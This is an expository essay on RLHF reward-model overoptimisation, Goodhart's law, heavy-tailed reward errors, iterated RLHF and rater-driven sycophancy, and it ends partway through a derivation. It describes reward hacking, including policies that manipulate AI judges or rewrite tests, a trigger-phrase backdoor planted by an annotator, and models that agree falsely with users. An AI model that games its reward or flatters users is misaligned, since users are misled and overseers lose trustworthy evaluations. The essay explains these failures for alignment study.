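# How Training Against a Flawed Evaluator Amplifies Its Errors

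## Training on an evaluator's judgments

Many AI systems, including the language models behind chatbots, learn part of their behaviour from scores. The system produces outputs, an evaluator grades them, and training makes outputs like the highly graded ones more common. The evaluator may be a paid human rater, a second model that predicts what raters would choose, a user pressing a thumbs-up button, an automatic test, or another AI system acting as judge. Developers rely on evaluators because they usually cannot write down what they want, such as a formula for a helpful answer, whereas most people can pick the better of two answers. But the system gets better at whatever earns a high grade, so if the evaluator is wrong in a consistent way, training pushes the system towards outputs that the evaluator wrongly favours.

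Much of the research on this problem concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method developers used to turn text predictors into assistants. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides RLHF into three steps: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model to it, and optimising the policy. The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt.

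### RLHF in three steps

RLHF starts from a model that can already produce passable answers, and people first compare some of those answers. In *Lecture 2* of his course on RLHF, Lambert uses the prompt "Explain why the sky is blue in one sentence". Answer A attributes the colour to Rayleigh scattering, in which air molecules scatter the short, blue wavelengths of sunlight more than the long ones. Answer B mentions light interacting with the atmosphere "and stuff". An annotator picks A. The record contains the prompt, the two answers and the winner, but no reason for the choice. To train InstructGPT, an early assistant model, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine answers at a time (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Each ranking yields between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons.

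The second step builds a stand-in for the annotators, because training needs far more scores than people can supply. This reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, r. To connect the numbers with the choices, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

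The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen. If three in four annotators choose answer A, the reward difference that fits their choices is ln 3, about 1.1. Developers fit the reward model by minimising −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), averaged over all the comparisons. Only the differences between rewards matter, so adding ten to every reward leaves the probabilities and the loss unchanged.

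The difference measures how reliably annotators pick one answer over the other, not how much better that answer is. It is larger for a pair where nearly all annotators prefer the tidier formatting than for a pair where they split over a factual error. Lambert calls the formula "a useful approximation".

The third step trains the policy to earn high rewards without straying too far from where it began:

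maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is a response that the policy π generates, and π₀ is the reference, usually the model before this stage of training. The second term is the KL divergence, the average of log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) over the policy's responses. It equals zero when the two distributions match, and it grows as the policy produces text that the reference would rarely produce. The coefficient β sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. Ouyang and colleagues included the penalty to limit overoptimisation, which means optimising the reward past the point where performance on the real goal starts to fall.

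For a fixed reward, this objective has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) only rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. (Some papers, including *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), write β for the inverse quantity, so that a larger β means harder optimisation.) Practical training algorithms only approximate the formula, but it describes their tendency well. Suppose A and B are the only possible answers, the reference gives them equal probability, and the reward gap is ln 3. With β at 1, the optimal policy answers A 75% of the time, which matches how often the annotators chose A. With β at one half it answers A 90% of the time, and with β at one quarter almost 99%, so the policy can end up far more one-sided than the annotators.

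The KL penalty discourages all movement away from the reference model, whether or not that movement is an improvement. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) points out that a small, well-targeted change could alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that the 2026 training recipes for GLM-5 and the Kimi models, which cover multi-turn tool use, omit this penalty. He considers automatically checkable rewards much less prone to overoptimisation than learned reward models.

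Best-of-n is a simpler procedure that uses the reward model without training the policy further. It samples n responses, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. The value of n sets the optimisation pressure, which is how strongly selection favours high scores. The procedure's KL divergence from the starting model has a standard formula, ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. If only one response in ten has some feature, and the reward model always scores responses with that feature above those without it, best-of-16 returns a response with the feature 81% of the time.

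*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that direct preference optimisation (DPO) also trains on preference data, but without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Because DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons, errors in them still reach the policy.

### Goodhart's law

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. The better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a later paraphrase. In RLHF, the measure is the reward model's score, called the proxy reward, and the goal it stands in for is called the true objective.

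Overoptimisation in this sense differs from overfitting, the usual worry in machine learning. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. Lambert stresses in *Lecture 9* that an overoptimised policy improves at the proxy on new prompts as well as old ones, while the proxy becomes a worse measure of the goal. Testing the policy on new prompts with the same reward model therefore won't reveal the problem.

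Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together. Regressional Goodhart is the mildest and the hardest to escape: selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for its noise. The highest-scoring of a thousand explanations of the blue sky probably owes part of its lead to a reward-model error in its favour. Gao and colleagues put a number on the loss for a simple case, in which the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise and both follow normal distributions. If the noise has mean zero, a response that scores s above average has an expected true quality above average of

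s · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

With equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real. True quality still rises with the score, only more slowly, so this kind of noise wastes effort but does no harm. However, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal. When very large discrepancies are common enough, increasing the measure can leave the goal less well met. The paper calls Goodhart's law weak when excess optimisation is useless and strong when it is harmful.

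Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches cases where the old relationship between score and quality no longer holds. If longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers even when they are so long that the extra text is padding. *Embedded Agency*, a 2019 survey of problems in the theory of rational agents, describes this form as harder to anticipate than the regressional one because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases. It compares the difference between the two forms to that between extrapolating and interpolating.

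In the causal form, the proxy and the goal are correlated only because of some third factor. Informative answers tend to be long, so length predicts quality, but padding an answer raises its score without adding information. Unlike the extremal case, this can happen at ordinary lengths.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with aims of its own. For instance, an annotator who wanted to plant a hidden flaw could prefer harmful answers whenever a certain trigger phrase appeared. Gao and colleagues apply the term to a policy that manipulates the proxy, which they thought the models in their 2022 work could not do. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists manipulating AI judges and rewriting tests as forms of reward hacking, the general term for earning a high proxy reward by means that do not serve the true objective.

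### How an evaluator goes wrong

Goodhart's law describes what happens when a faulty measure is optimized, but not where the fault came from. Gao and colleagues explain that RLHF has two possible gaps, one between the reward model and the annotators' labels, and another between those labels and what people actually want. A reward model that matched the labels perfectly would close only the first gap. Any type of evaluator can be compromised, meaning that its scores depart systematically from the intended goal. These faults fall roughly into six kinds.

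- A learned copy contains random error. Annotators slip and disagree (those working for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another about 73% of the time), and a reward model fits only a finite sample of their choices. The resulting errors may point in no particular direction overall. Once the reward model is finished, though, they stay fixed, and optimisation selects the responses where they happen to be favourable.

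- Raters share a bias. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a taste for longer answers and for fluent but wrong ones among the common faults in preference data; a taste for agreement, or sycophancy, is another. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, go further and argue that many annotations express no settled preference at all, and that the inconsistencies lean in particular directions. Collecting more labels from the same raters does not help here. It estimates the bias more precisely.

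- The evaluator lacks information. A rater may see what a program prints and never the program, or read a summary without the source. Casper and colleagues separate this from tasks that people judge badly even with everything in view and plenty of time. The first problem has an obvious remedy, at least in principle. For the second they see no complete remedy within RLHF.

- The output influences the evaluator. Raters approve what seems good to them, so an answer can win by being persuasive or by sounding sure of itself. With a user in the evaluator's place, a conversation could also change the beliefs or tastes behind later ratings.

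- The evaluator depends on the model's own outputs. Annotators can choose only among the answers in front of them, and those answers usually come from the model in training or a close relative. If better-written answers also happen to favour some brand or political view, a vote for the writing counts as a vote for the view. Where an AI system does the judging, the reward inherits that system's blind spots too.

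- The evaluator has a bug. A unit test may contain the wrong expected value, or a grading script may misread a correctly formatted answer. Shapira and colleagues treat a biased score from such a checker as a specification failure, in contrast to a biased reward model, which reflects the opinions of its raters. The distinction has a practical side: once engineers find a bug they can usually fix it, whereas raters' opinions are harder to change.

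### Amplification and self-reinforcement

Two questions about a compromised evaluator are easy to confuse. The first is whether a single round of training makes the policy show the evaluator's error more often. The second is whether that increase makes the next round worse.

The closed-form solution answers the first question for simple cases. Suppose that raters, faced with two equally accurate answers, pick the more confident-sounding one 60% of the time. This mild bias corresponds to a reward gap of ln 1.5, about 0.4. Suppose also that one in ten of the starting model's responses sounds confident and that the responses otherwise earn equal rewards. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy sounds confident in about 86% of its responses. Training has amplified the bias without any change in the evaluator. Amplification does require a reward that favours the trait and a starting model that sometimes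 shows it, since multiplying a probability of zero by any factor leaves zero. On the first condition, Shapira and colleagues say that optimisation can amplify a bias in the reward but does not create it.

The second question arises because developers rarely stop after one round of training. In the procedure that Ouyang and colleagues describe, developers can collect new comparisons on the current best policy, fit a new reward model and train again, although most of the comparisons for InstructGPT came from models at an earlier stage of training. Repeating the process often helps because a trained policy produces responses unlike those the reward model learned from, and the new judgments cover these responses. Gao and colleagues recommend it for that reason. But it works only if annotators mark bad responses down when they see them, and raters who like confident answers will keep favoring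 them in each new round.

An error becomes self-reinforcing when its effects make it larger or more likely in the next round. This can happen through the data. If a policy nearly always sounds confident, there are few hedged answers for anyone to prefer, and its text may end up in the training material of later models. It can also happen through the evaluator, when users come to share a view that the system keeps promoting or developers build the next AI judge from the current policy. As part of a hypothesis meant to unify a large literature, Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish "optimization amplification" from "evaluator–policy co-adaptation". They suspect that co-adaptation often stabilises shared blind spots instead of removing them.

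An error can grow from one round of training to the next without reinforcing itself. If the second round starts from the trained policy and uses the same rewards, the formula multiplies each probability by exp(r/β) again, which gives the same result as a single round with β halved. The error then grows only because the policy has been optimised more. To show self-reinforcement, a researcher has to show that the first round changed the second round's rewards or data. The natural comparison is with a run that had the same amount of training, but whose earlier outputs did not affect its later data or evaluator.

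## A reward model learned from sound labels

The mildest flaw an evaluator can have is that it learned imperfectly from correct labels. Even if every comparison in the training data is labelled correctly, a reward model has to generalise from a limited number of comparisons to every response the policy might produce, and it will misjudge some of them. Any harm from optimising against the model then comes from these generalisation errors alone, so this case is a useful control for cases where the labels are also wrong.

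Human annotators cannot supply the control, because nobody can check their labels against a known set of correct preferences. They are also expensive, and measuring how quality changes under optimisation takes many labels. Gao and colleagues avoided both problems by using a model in place of the annotators.

### A gold model in place of people

The researchers used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the gold reward model, treating its scores as the truth. For each pair of answers to a prompt, the one with the higher score always counted as the preferred answer. The researchers produced 100,000 comparisons this way, kept 10% for testing, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They dropped two even smaller proxies that barely beat chance.

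They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model. The policy had 1.2 billion parameters in most runs. They shifted the scores so the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one.

The proxy score kept rising as they optimised harder. The gold score rose at first and then fell.

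One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Choosing the best of 10 answers by the score of a small proxy gave "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Choosing from 100 gave an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. With 30,000 samples, the chosen answer was a pothole, and its gold score of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's. Scores on single prompts vary erratically like this, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts. The gold model's scores also count as correct only because the experiment defines them that way, since most people would say that the sponge is a better answer than the pothole.

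### The two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. (KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so its root is the more natural scale.) If R is the gain in gold reward, their fitted laws are:

Best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

In both laws, *a* determines the early gains and *b* determines how strongly the curve bends down. Their values differ between the two methods and between reward models.

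To illustrate how the best-of-n law behaves, let a = 1 and b = 0.25, which are round numbers, not measurements. The standard formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n converts each distance into a number of samples.

| Distance d | Samples n (approximate) | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 24 million | 0 |

The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) = 2. By d = 3 it has fallen by a quarter, so a developer who drew 22,000 samples per prompt would do no better than one who drew six. The proxy scores would still be rising, so the developer could not detect the decline from them.

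Under the reinforcement-learning law, the gain peaks where log d = a/b − 1 and then declines more gently than under the best-of-n law. It disappears entirely at about 2.7 times the peak distance, compared with twice for best-of-n. The law cannot hold very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues tried a version with a finite slope there, but it extrapolated substantially worse.

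KL divergences for best-of-n and reinforcement learning are not comparable. Best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, and its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the result of the last one, and without a penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Reinforcement learning therefore moves much further in KL divergence for the same improvement and for the same amount of damage. When the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold reward.

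The researchers found these formulas by trying different curve shapes, which is a weak basis for a law. The best-of-n formula has stronger support, because they chose it using data up to n = 1,000 and only then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, where the results matched the prediction. They never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models did better. As their size increased, *b* fell smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the same value of *a* fitted all sizes. Under the best-of-n law, the peak's height is *a*²/(4*b*), so halving *b* doubles both the largest possible gain and the distance at which it occurs.

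Training on more comparisons also helped, although reward models of every size stayed close to chance with fewer than about 2,000. Using four times as many different comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but going over the same comparisons four times did not change it at all. The researchers could not find a simple formula for how a and b depend on the amount of data.

The size of the policy mattered less than the researchers had expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation. Both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, so the more capable policy did not appear to find the reward model's weak points sooner. The comparison covered only two sizes, though.

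Developers commonly add a KL penalty to limit overoptimisation, but in these runs the penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance from the initial policy without measurably improving the gold score. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping training early would have done. Gao and colleagues switched the penalty off for their other experiments, but warned that the result for the penalty could be particularly sensitive to training settings.

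### Why independent normal noise cannot make quality fall

The curves show the decline but not its cause. Random error in the reward model, in its simplest form, cannot explain the decline on its own.

Let Q be the true quality of a response, Z the reward model's error, and P = Q + Z the proxy score. Suppose that Q and Z are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and define

λ = Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(Z))

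Now split the true quality into λP and a remainder, W = Q − λP. The covariance between W and P is Var(Q) − λ(Var(Q) + Var(Z)), which equals zero. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so the proxy score carries no information about W, whose average is zero whatever the score. This yields the regressional formula given earlier:

E[Q | P] = λP

Best-of-n and the KL-penalised policy both favour responses based only on P, so the average quality of their responses is λ times the average proxy score. Since λ is positive, raising the average proxy score also raises average quality. Optimising a very poor reward model with λ = 0.01 would still raise average quality, though by only 1% of the apparent improvement.

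The exact solution for the KL-penalised policy gives a sharper result, because its factor exp(P/β) equals exp(Q/β) · exp(Z/β). Multiplying a normal density by exp(x/β) moves its mean up by its variance divided by β. Average quality therefore rises by Var(Q)/β, exactly as much as it would without any noise. The noise has a cost all the same, because the policy has to move further from its starting point to get there. In terms of d,

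gain in quality = d · √2 · Var(Q) / √(Var(Q) + Var(Z))

This is a straight line, which is the fitted law with b = 0. If both variances equal 1, quality rises by 1 for each unit of d while the proxy score rises by 2.

Gao and colleagues attribute the difference between the slope of the proxy score and the coefficient a to this regressional effect. They expect the bend, b, to come mainly from extremal Goodhart, because optimised responses differ from those the reward model was trained on.

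The derivation depends on the noise being independent of quality, and there is no particular reason why a reward model's errors should be. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show how little it takes to break. They consider problems with definite right answers. Suppose that the scores of correct answers and the scores of wrong answers each follow a normal distribution, and that correct answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more. With few samples the difference in averages dominates, and choosing the top score helps. With many samples the spread takes over, because the highest of n normal draws lies about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

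n* = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviations)²) )

Suppose the mean scores of correct and wrong answers are 1.5 apart, with standard deviations of 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for wrong ones. The crossover then comes at about 90 samples. Beyond that, accuracy eventually falls towards zero, even though both groups of scores are normally distributed.

Yano and colleagues looked for this pattern in public reward models that rank near the top of a standard benchmark. They used 2,878 combinations of a maths or programming problem with a language model, each with 10,000 responses. Correct responses scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong responses often varied more. Accuracy under best-of-n rose steadily in some settings, levelled off in others, and rose and then fell in the rest. The labels used to train these public models were surely imperfect, so the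 experiment is not a pure control. But it judged responses by whether the answer was correct, not by a larger model's opinion, so the decline is unlikely to be peculiar to gold reward models.

The same calculation gives a stopping rule that needs no answer key. The rule fits two normal distributions to the scores seen so far, treats the higher-scoring group as the correct answers, and stops sampling once n passes the estimated crossover. In tests with one reward model especially prone to overoptimisation, the rule improved accuracy on the affected problems and used less computation. It didn't help where accuracy was still rising.

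### Heavy tails and the limits of the KL penalty

Errors can also be dangerous because they are extreme. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) find that whether a KL penalty protects against a faulty reward model depends on the tail of the error distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Stock-market returns are a familiar example, while the normal distribution is light-tailed.

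Their first theorem says that if rewards under the starting policy are heavy-tailed, then some other policy has an average reward as high as you like and a KL divergence from the starting policy as small as you like. The construction is simple. Pick a high threshold t, and raise the total probability of all responses with rewards above t to c/t, for some constant c. Those responses contribute at least c to the average reward. The KL divergence is at most about

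(c/t) · ln(1 / P(reward > t))

For a heavy-tailed reward the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the whole expression shrinks to zero as the threshold rises.

For example, suppose the probability of a reward above t is 1/t³, and let c = 5. With a threshold of 1,000, the new policy produces a response with a reward above the threshold 0.5% of the time. Those rewards average 1,500, so they add about 7.5 to the average reward, for a KL divergence of about 0.07. With a threshold of one million, the same gain requires a KL divergence of only about 0.0001. This doesn't work for a normally distributed reward, because the logarithm grows like t²/2 and the required KL divergence rises with the threshold.

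A policy of this kind behaves almost exactly like the starting model, but very rarely it produces an output that the reward model scores extremely high. If those high scores come from error and true quality is light-tailed, the proxy reward can grow without limit while average quality barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart".

They also prove that if error and true quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty increases true quality without bound. The derivation for normal noise is a special case of this result.

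A small KL divergence does not by itself guarantee that a policy is safe from reward-model error. The theorem shows that the catastrophic policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues say that whether training finds them depends on its dynamics. With a fixed penalty coefficient, they think it more likely that reward and divergence will both grow large, which leaves room for real improvement. They are more worried about a common variant in which developers hold the divergence at a target value. In that case, once the proxy reward is large, making rare exploits more extreme raises it more than improving ordinary responses does, and they expect true quality to end up near where it started.

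Bounding the reward prevents the problem, but it has a drawback if the true objective is itself heavy-tailed. For example, an automated trader with clipped rewards would get the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds* uses a different approach.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, a related measure that penalizes large increases in the probability of rare responses more heavily. For a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, fixing this divergence limits how much the proxy reward can grow.

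The evidence so far suggests that real reward models don't have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used the larger one, which has 7 billion parameters, to score 16,000 sequences from a chat model. The scores for the chat model's text looked approximately normal. Those for random text were light-tailed under the smaller reward model and ambiguous under the larger. An automated search found some high-scoring token sequences, but they were so improbable that using the best one 1% of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence (the unit for all KL figures here) and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so worse ones may exist.

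Light-tailed errors are harmless when they are independent of quality, so if the errors in the experiments of Gao and colleagues were light-tailed, the fall in gold reward needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues think it fell because error and quality are not independent: the features that earn undeserved reward may themselves make a response worse. They also give an example in which light-tailed errors average zero at every level of quality but still cause trouble, because they are large for middling responses and absent for very good and very bad ones. The highest proxy scores then go almost entirely to middling responses, and selecting harder still yields middling responses. I see no conflict between this and the extremal Goodhart account.

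 The features in question could be exactly those that become common once a policy leaves the reward model's training distribution.

### Measurements on newer models

The gold model used in 2022 would be small by today's standards. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the set-up with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Aouad and colleagues wanted to find how the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data, a relationship Gao and colleagues had been unable to establish.

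Their theory treats the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Let M be the number of comparisons, K the permitted KL divergence, and p the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Then no method of using the data can achieve an average gain of more than

s · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The K in this bound reproduces the early rise in proportion to d. The other term is a ceiling that depends on the data. A policy can do no better than pick the best of the responses that the comparisons give information about, and the best of many normal draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. With p = 1, for example, increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 37%.

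Aouad and colleagues covered the same range in their experiment, training proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons and testing them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For every proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached. With the smallest proxies, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. Its fit was statistically indistinguishable from that of plain log M (99.0%) for these proxies, although √(log M) did significantly better for the larger ones. The general pattern held when noise changed about a third of the labels.

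The theory suggests letting the KL limit grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data would justify about 2.3 more nats. It also implies that if the proxy equalled the expected true reward given the comparisons, optimising it harder would eventually stop raising the true reward but would never lower it. Scarce data alone therefore makes the true reward level off, and it falls only if the reward model draws the wrong conclusions from its data.

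*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used creative writing to study a newer type of evaluator, a language model that reads two responses and writes a verdict. A 32-billion-parameter gold judge, trained on Reddit users' votes for stories, labelled data for proxy judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The proxy judges then trained policies of up to 8 billion parameters through an online form of DPO, with new pairs of stories from the current policy at each step. The researchers used the gold judge's verdicts to rate the policies' quality on the Elo system, which is also used in chess.

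Some of the 2022 findings held up. Larger judges generally produced better policies, even when the judge was already bigger than the policy. Weaker regularisation did no visible harm, and the weakest setting gave the highest gold rating. In the runs with recorded divergences, that setting peaked at 1,122, compared with 357 for the strongest. This fits the earlier view that the KL penalty slows the policy's movement away from its starting point, if the runs ended before the policies had moved too far.

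By contrast, larger policies peaked earlier when trained by judges that reason before giving a verdict. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter one around step 320, while the two smallest were still near their best when training ended after about 460 steps. Larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner after all, although steps and KL divergence are different scales, and the experiment does not identify the mechanism.

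Accuracy on a fixed test set also poorly predicted how well a judge would train a policy. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold judge more often than judges that answered directly, but the direct judges trained the policy with the higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. Within one training run, a judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. The judge's errors do damage on the odd responses that a policy produces under optimisation, and a test set of human-written stories contains few of these.

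These results are also a reason for caution about gold models. In one run where the gold judge gave high ratings, 94% of the policy's stories began with the same line. When Raychev and colleagues had a different, much larger judge compare stories from the direct-judge and reasoning-judge runs, it preferred the direct-judge stories in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. The gold and proxy judges came from the same model family, so some of the measured advantage may reflect shared preferences.

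### Fresh labels in repeated rounds

Gao and colleagues also used their formula to estimate how much fresh comparisons and a new reward model in each round would help. Suppose that a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, that distances add up from round to round, and that a and b stay the same throughout. The total gain is k times the gain from one round of length d/k:

R = k · (d/k) · (a − b·log(d/k)) = d(a − b·log d) + b·d·log k

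The benefit of the extra labelling is the last term, b·d·log k. With illustrative values of a = 1, b = 0.25 and d = 20, a single round gains about 5.0, and splitting it into four rounds adds about 6.9. Fresh labels do not reduce the losses already included in a, such as those from independent noise.

This calculation is optimistic. It lets the gain grow without limit as the rounds get shorter, and Gao and colleagues say that it must break down below some minimum distance. It also keeps a and b constant, which assumes that a policy that has already improved three times has as much left to gain as a new one.

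Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the experiment on a small scale in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled responses to 1,000 instructions in each of four rounds. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the main reward models had 70 million. They compared different ways of carrying data, reward models and policies from one round to the next, usually with eight random seeds.

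Repetition helped. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept positive scores at high divergences. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, but the improvements shrank and, for most methods, had largely levelled off after three rounds. Every variant still showed some overoptimisation after four rounds.

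The method of combining the data mattered a good deal. Pooling all the comparisons collected so far worked better than using only the latest batch or a constant-size sample from all batches. Pooling takes more compute, since the training set grows every round. Averaging the scores or weights of successive reward models did not match pooling for the smaller reward models, though averaging scores came close for those with 160 million parameters.

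Results also depended on which policy each round started from. The most reliable approach was to discard the optimised policy and train the original model again with the improved reward model. Carrying the latest policy forward, which is closer to what the formula of Gao and colleagues describes, gave the worst results. Policies that had overoptimised early did not recover, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's responses. Even a good reward model can only reward better responses if the policy still produces some. Starting from a blend of the old and new policies improved results gradually, but did not rescue the most overoptimised runs.

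Both the formula and the experiment assume a sound labeller. In these experiments the policy's outputs do change the next round's data, but in a way that counteracts the error. When a response exploits the old reward model, the labeller prefers the alternative, and the new reward model learns to score the exploit lower. This correction fails if the labeller favours the exploit, as biased raters or a model that labels its own responses may.

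## Raters who prefer agreement

New labels cannot correct a reward model's error if the raters favour that error too. For example, if raters prefer answers that agree with the user, even a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would reward sycophancy.

### What raters choose

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five now-obsolete assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. All five gave warmer feedback on a text when the user claimed to like it. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

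To find the cause, Sharma and colleagues analyzed HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons that Anthropic collected from crowdworkers. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. They then used a logistic regression to estimate how much each feature raised a response's chance of being preferred, with the other features held equal. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model (another name for a reward model) trained on the same data.

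No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest features, although an authoritative tone mattered more in some versions of the analysis. Truthful responses also won more often, so the raters cared about accuracy too. But the agreement feature covered true beliefs, false beliefs and personal preferences, so it does not isolate harmful agreement.

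In a second experiment, the researchers had a model write persuasive defences of 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space, and kept the best of 4,096 attempts at each. The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored these defences above a bare denial, such as "That seems wrong to me", 95% of the time. This comparison favours the defence, since the denial explains nothing. The defence usually scored lower than a truthful answer that explained the error, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored higher 45% of the time.

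Crowdworkers made 1,330 of the same comparisons between defences and explained corrections, without looking anything up. They too usually chose the correction, but less often as the misconceptions got harder. Sharma and colleagues note that these workers were not the users who held the mistaken belief. Some of their errors may therefore have come from failing to spot a convincing falsehood rather than from preferring agreement.

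In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated warranted from unwarranted agreement by using a language model to judge whether each user's claims deserved agreement and whether each response agreed with them. They applied this grader to HH-RLHF, to votes by users of the public website Chatbot Arena, and to Community Alignment, a set of comparisons by annotators in five countries.

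| Data set | Preferred response more agreeable, minus less agreeable | Only the preferred response agreed wrongly | Only the rejected response agreed wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 points | 8.8% | 6.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 points | 10.9% | 8.8% |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 points | 6.6% | 6.5% |

Raters tended to prefer agreeable responses, but often when the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think this weakens the simple account in which annotators teach models to flatter. They also point out that when a data set is full of valid claims, raters could reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model that agreement itself earns reward. When users made mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, the preference for agreeable responses was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but slightly negative in Community Alignment.

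Raters may also respond to tone more than to substance. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a study of how models preserve a user's self-image, examined 1,404 requests for personal advice from three preference data sets. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but they were no more likely than the rejected answers to accept the user's framing of the problem.

### When training increases agreement

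These preferences are modest, so the damage depends on whether optimisation amplifies them. Shapira and colleagues derive an exact condition under which optimisation makes sycophancy worse.

Take one prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let A equal 1 for a response that agrees and 0 for one that corrects the user. Write η for 1/β, so that a larger η means more optimisation pressure. In this notation, the closed-form solution given earlier is

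π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(η·r(y)) / Z, where Z = E₀[exp(η·r)]

and E₀ is an average over the starting policy's responses. The trained policy agrees at the rate E₀[A · exp(η·r)] / Z. Subtracting the starting rate, E₀[A], leaves

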